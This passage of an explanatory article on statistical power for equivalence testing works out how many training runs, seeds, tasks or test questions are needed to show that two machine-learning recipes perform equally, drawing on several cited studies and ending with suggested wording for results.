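where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A negative answer means zero power, because the upper limit has dropped below the lower one and no average difference could pass.

If the recipes are truly equal (Δ = 0), the power formula simplifies to 2Φ(δ/SE − 1.645) − 1. At 80% power, the 20% of failures split evenly, with 10% above the upper limit and 10% below the lower one. The normal value with 10% above it is 1.282, so the margin δ must be at least 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 standard errors on each side.

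The run count follows from the standard error. With n runs of each recipe on one task and a seed standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference is √(2σ²/n). Putting this into the condition gives

n ≥ 2σ² × [z(1 − α) + z((1 + power)/2)]² / δ²,

where α is the significance level and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. At the 5% level with 80% power, n is about 17.1 × σ²/δ². If the seed noise is as large as the margin, each recipe needs 18 runs.

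Knopov and Shvai derive this formula for training runs and refine it by replacing the normal values with t values, because the standard error in a small experiment has to be estimated from the data. The run counts they report from the refined formula never differ by more than one from those given by the exact method in Shieh's *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (2016). They do not trust the formula below five runs per method, and they advise using five whenever it gives a smaller number.

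### What a narrow margin costs

Halving the equivalence margin quadruples the number of runs needed, because the standard error must also halve and it shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Lakens gives sample sizes for comparing two groups of people, where showing equivalence within 0.2 standard deviations takes 429 people per group and showing it within 0.1 takes 1,713.

The formula also squares the seed noise, so the number of runs needed varies enormously between tasks. For the three MultiBERTs tasks described earlier, Knopov and Shvai calculate that parity within one percentage point takes 3 runs per recipe on MNLI (which they would raise to 5), 5 on SST-2 and 636 on RTE. Even a five-point margin takes 27 runs on RTE. Showing parity within one point on RTE is therefore impractical, especially for a test of only 277 questions. Finding a winner can also take many runs. *Position*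 (2024), a paper on benchmarking in reinforcement learning, reports that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds for each combination of algorithm and test environment.

All these counts assume that the recipes are exactly equal, which is the case that needs the fewest runs. If the true difference is half the margin, 80% power takes almost three times as many runs, and the number grows without limit as the difference approaches the margin. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates on SST-2. For that comparison, the formula gives 6 runs per setting if the settings are equal, but 116 if the true difference is the 0.84 points they observed.

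The SST-2 comparison requires 5 runs. That would rise to 20 with the textbook allowance for noise from the choice of test questions, but the allowance is unnecessary when all runs are scored on the same test set.

The same formula gives the number of test questions needed to compare two finished models. Singh applies it to compressed language models, where the noise depends on how often only one of the two models answers a question correctly. For a compressed model and its original, this typically happens on 14% of questions in the knowledge test MMLU, and Singh calculates that showing parity there takes 2,164 questions within ±2 points and 8,656 within ±1 point. GPQA is a harder test, but showing parity within ±2 points takes only 749 questions because the rate is about 5%.

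Singh's counts are too low for the stated 80% power. The calculation uses 0.84, the normal value for putting the whole 20% chance of failure on one side. TOST can fail on either side, so the 20% must be split between them, which requires 1.28. With 2,164 questions the power is about 60%, and reaching 80% takes about 3,000. The same error probably explains Singh's remark that detecting a difference takes more data than showing equivalence at the same margin. With the correct value, showing equivalence takes about 9% more data.

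### Two runs per method

Knopov's comparison of the standard way to train joint energy-based models with an adapted one, mentioned earlier, is an example of a study done without first doing this calculation. These models classify images and also score how typical an image is of the training data. Knopov tested how well the scores from each training method separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

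The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. Each run's result was its average AUROC over five collections of unfamiliar images:

| Training method | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6998 | 0.7047 | 0.7022 |
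| Adapted | 0.7003 | 0.7155 | 0.7079 |

The adapted method led by 0.0056, and the whole lead came from one good run. The equivalence margin was ±0.01 because Knopov judged a smaller gain not worth the extra work of implementing the adapted method. The test gave a p-value of 0.33 and a 90% confidence interval from −0.032 to +0.043, so the data are compatible with differences more than three times the margin in either direction.

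The experiment had almost no chance of showing parity, whatever the true difference between the methods. With two runs per method, the interval typically extends 0.023 on each side of the observed difference, more than twice the margin. Even an observed difference of exactly zero would not have shown parity unless the four runs were unusually close together, which is why the success rate in the simulation was roughly 3%.

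With the observed seed noise of 0.008, the formula gives 12 runs per method for 80% power if the methods are identical. If the true gap is the observed 0.0056, 12 runs per method would show equivalence only 36% of the time, and 80% power would take about 42. For identical methods, widening the equivalence margin to ±0.02 would reduce the requirement to the minimum of five runs, and tightening it to ±0.005 would raise it to 45.

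The figure of 12 is very uncertain because it relies on a noise estimate from two runs per method. Under the usual assumption that scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the noise means the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 4 to about 430. Knopov and Shvai call their answer an order-of-magnitude statement.

### Starting with a pilot

Knopov and Shvai recommend estimating the seed noise from a pilot of four to six runs per method, then running a new experiment of the size the formula gives. The final test should exclude the pilot runs. Reusing them would make the run count depend on data that also enter the test, and the researcher would have to show separately that the false-claim rate stays at 5%.

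They tried the procedure on the 1,000 image-classifier runs described earlier, which all used the same recipe, so the true difference was zero. They repeatedly drew a pilot of five runs per method, calculated the run count, drew that many fresh runs and applied the equivalence test:

| Margin (points) | Runs per method needed | Median run count from pilots | Parity shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1.73 | 12 | 9 | 66% |
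| ±1 | 33 | 24 | 60% |

About two-thirds of the pilots led to an experiment that was too small. A variance estimated from few runs is more often too low than too high, because occasional large overestimates balance many small underestimates. This classifier also has rare bad seeds, and about 60% of ten-run pilots include none of the worst 5% of seeds. The problem was smaller but still present without the bad seeds, in a version with normally distributed scores, where parity was shown about 70% of the time.

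The remedy is to use a pessimistic estimate of the noise. Knopov and Shvai took the upper 80% confidence bound for the pilot variance, which for five runs per method means multiplying the variance by about 1.74. At the wider margin, the success rate rose to 80%, and the average number of runs, including the pilot, rose from 34 to 50. At the narrower margin, the success rate rose to 78%, and the average rose from 77 runs to 121. This is a large increase, but training fewer models saves little if the result is undecided.

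A pilot can also miss a failure that would change the conclusion. Suppose one in twenty runs of recipe B collapses and scores 20 points lower, which makes B one point worse than A on average. Five runs of B will include no collapse 77% of the time. In those cases, if B's runs closely match A's, the test will usually show parity within a one-point margin, although the true difference equals that margin. Knopov and Shvai advise inspecting individual runs for such failures and comparing the failure rates separately.

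### More seeds or more tasks

A researcher with several tasks has to decide whether to spend the compute on more seeds or on more tasks. Take a seed standard deviation σ of 1 point and a standard deviation τ of 1 point in the true difference between tasks. These values would give single-seed differences a variance of 3, almost exactly what the eight differences have. With a separate training run for every seed in every cell, the average difference over T tasks with n seeds per cell has variance

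τ²/T + 2σ²/(nT).

For 80% power at a margin of ±1 point, this variance can be at most (1/2.93)², or 0.117. For a claim about tasks in general, the requirements are:

| Seeds per cell | Tasks needed | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 52 |
| 2 | 18 | 72 |
| 3 | 15 | 90 |
| 5 | 12 | 120 |
| 10 | 11 | 220 |
| Unlimited | 9 | – |

Extra tasks reduce both parts of the variance, while extra seeds reduce only the second. If the researcher can find enough suitable tasks, using one seed per cell needs the fewest runs to support this claim, though it gives no reliable result for any single task. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from a research network, also describes this trade-off between more benchmarks and more repetitions of each.

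Adding seeds alone cannot bring the eight-task experiment to 80% power. With unlimited seeds, the true difference on each task would be known, but those differences would still vary across tasks with a standard deviation (τ) of 1 point, and power would be 76%. If τ were 2 points, reaching 80% power would take 35 tasks with unlimited seeds and 52 with one seed per cell.

If the researcher wants to show parity only on average over these eight tasks, the first term disappears and three seeds per cell are enough, for a total of 48 training runs. One seed per cell on 26 tasks would take 52 runs and support a much broader claim. A fixed suite makes sense if it covers everything the model has to do, or if no other suitable tasks exist.

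The distinction between a fixed suite and tasks in general also applies to test questions. A 2026 publication by NIST, the US standards agency, separates "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on a broader population of similar questions, according to the trade news site Executive Gov.

Showing parity on every task takes far more runs. With eight tasks, each needs 97% power, which at a margin of ±1 point takes 30 runs of each recipe per task, or 480 runs in total. A margin of ±2 points would reduce this to 8 runs of each recipe per task, or 128 in total.

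#### One model for all tasks

When one model supplies all of a recipe's scores, the shift they share, with standard deviation ω, adds a third term. With n runs of each recipe, the variance becomes

τ²/T + 2σ²/(nT) + 2ω²/n.

If ω is 0.5 points, the last term alone is 0.5/n, which stays below 0.117 only if n is at least 5. With fewer than five runs per recipe, no number of tasks is enough. With five, this term uses up most of the allowed variance, so the researcher would need 84 tasks. With ten runs per recipe, 18 tasks are enough.

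Because each model is scored on all the tasks, ten runs per recipe means 20 training runs, compared with at least 52 if every cell had a separate run. The saving depends on ω being small. If ω were 1 point, each recipe would need at least 18 runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a similar limit for benchmarks graded by a language model, where adding questions stops helping beyond a certain point.

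The normal approximation makes all these designs look slightly better than they are. With t values, the 26 tasks become 28, the 9 tasks become 11, and the minimum of 5 shared runs becomes 6. Three seeds are still enough for the fixed suite of eight.

### Ways to save runs

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to claim only non-inferiority. That test can fail on only one side, so the 1.28 in the formula becomes 0.84 and the run count falls by 28%. If the cheaper recipe is truly slightly better, the run count falls further.

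#### Matching seeds

Another option is to train both recipes with the same seeds and analyse the difference for each seed. If a seed that helps A also tends to help B, part of the noise cancels. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that if both recipes' scores have variance σ² and correlation ρ across seeds, pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, one matched pair of runs estimates the difference as precisely as ten unmatched pairs.

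Sharma measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between matched-seed runs with and without a basic income, in a simulated economy where a learning program sets taxes. For the effect on output per person, the interval from matched seeds was a tenth as wide as the one that ignored the matching. This is probably because the seed determines which of a few broad tax policies the program settles on, and adding a basic income doesn't change that choice.

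Training recipes often have no such shared structure. When Knopov and Shvai compared two optimisers and two activation functions in small image classifiers, the correlations between runs with the same seed were −0.23 and −0.44. Because these correlations are negative, matching seeds would increase the total number of runs needed, from 28 to 36 for the optimisers and from 20 to 28 for the activation functions. With only ten pairs per comparison, the true correlations could be zero, but there is no sign of the large positive values in Sharma's simulation. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and two recipes that use the sequence differently may have little in common.

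Matching the two recipes' runs halves the test's degrees of freedom, which widens the interval when there are few seeds. A pilot can show whether the correlation between matched runs is high enough to compensate. Once the runs are matched, the analysis has to use the matched differences, because ignoring a negative correlation makes the interval too narrow and can produce a false claim of parity.

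#### Using the training logs

Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, tried to remove some of the noise after training. If runs with low error early in training also tend to finish with high accuracy, an analyst can subtract the part of each final score that the early error predicts. The adjustment narrows the interval around the average difference without changing the difference. Huang trained each of three kinds of image model 50 times on each of three data sets, for 450 runs, and fitted the adjustment separately for each model. A joint fit could have removed a real difference between the models along with the noise.

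With 50 runs per model, the adjustment narrowed the interval in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. The largest reduction was equivalent to adding about ten runs per model. With 10 runs per model, the adjustment widened the interval in all nine comparisons, because estimating it added more noise than the adjustment removed. The adjustment therefore doesn't help researchers who claim parity from a few runs.

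Huang chose the early measurement in advance. Searching the logs for the best predictor among 672 to 1,719 candidates increased the noise in six of the nine settings. In hindsight, every setting had a useful predictor, but 50 runs were usually too few to identify it reliably.

The seed noise in these experiments ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points. At a margin of ±0.5 points, the formula gives 33 runs per recipe for the noisiest setting and the minimum of five for the least noisy. Choosing a less noisy benchmark would save far more runs than adjusting the scores.

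#### Varying more in each run

Ideally, every run would draw new data, choose new initial weights and repeat the search for good settings, but this usually takes far too much compute. Bouthillier and colleagues report that a procedure using about one fifty-first of the compute gets closer to the ideal result when it varies more of the random choices. This makes a given number of runs more representative, but the number of runs must still satisfy the formula.

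#### Stopping early

Researchers can also check the result as data come in and stop once it is clear. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language-model evaluations, reports that this saves many test questions when the models differ clearly, but that close models, the kind a parity claim concerns, may need almost the whole benchmark. Early stopping also needs a test designed for repeated checks, because rerunning an ordinary equivalence test after every new run and stopping when it passes gives a researcher many chances to make a false claim.

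#### Protocols for three seeds

Some methods are meant to give a sound analysis with very few runs. In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) proposes training both recipes with the same three seeds and claiming an improvement only if a bootstrap interval for the average difference lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05. The sign-flip test randomly reverses the signs of the differences and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

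With three seeds, the smallest p-value the sign-flip test can give is 0.25, the same as for the Wilcoxon test. Du's protocol therefore never found a significant improvement, and the estimated p-values were 0.24 or higher in every scenario. In one text-classification scenario, the new recipe scored 1.03 points higher, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.20, but the p-value was still 0.24. Du intends this caution to curb exaggerated claims of progress. But the protocol's non-significant results, like those of the rank tests on five tasks, are no evidence of parity. Du suggests that the protocol can detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, though the sign-flip test needs at least six to reach significance.

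Du also tested the protocol on two identical recipes and found a difference of exactly zero. Because the recipes also shared seeds, they produced the same models, so the check does not show how the protocol treats two different recipes that perform equally well.

The bootstrap interval is also unsafe as evidence of parity, because resampling only two or three values understates their variance. With two runs, it does so by a factor of two. In Knopov's experiment, the bootstrap gave a 95% interval of −0.005 to +0.016, while the t-based 90% interval was more than three times as wide. When seed noise dominates and each recipe has two runs, a 95% bootstrap interval contains a true difference of zero only about two-thirds of the time. Knopov and Shvai recommend the t-based interval for three runs or fewer.

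### What each budget allows a paper to say

Most comparisons will show neither a difference nor equivalence. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed language model and its original, and tested each for a difference and for equivalence within ±2 points. Of these, 1,207 (71%) showed neither. Singh recommends that researchers whose budget falls short evaluate more questions, declare a wider margin, or report the difference and its interval "without calling it certified". Researchers who widen the margin have to do so before they see the results.

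Tomek and colleagues draw the line between "no evidence of a difference" and "evidence of no meaningful difference". They ask authors to state the margin prominently and justify it. For a comparison like the running example, with σ and τ at 1 point and a margin of ±1, the wording could be:

| Experiment and result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One run per recipe, both models scored on all eight tasks | "These two models differ by 0.6 points on average. We did not measure how much retraining would change this." |
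| One run in each cell, eight tasks, interval extends beyond the margin | "No detected difference; gaps of up to 1.8 points not excluded." |
| The same data, with B named beforehand as the cheaper recipe | "B is not worse than A by one point or more, on average." |
| Three seeds per cell, eight tasks, interval inside the margin | "Equivalent within ±1 point on average over these eight tasks." |
| One seed per cell, 28 tasks, interval inside the margin | "Equivalent within ±1 point on average over tasks of this kind." |
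| Thirty seeds per cell, eight tasks, every task passes | "Equivalent within ±1 point on each of these eight tasks." |

If the recipes are equal, the run counts give the researcher a good chance of reaching each conclusion, but they don't guarantee it. If a large experiment gives a 90% interval from −0.2 to +1.1 points, the correct wording is still "no detected difference; gaps of up to 1.1 points not excluded".
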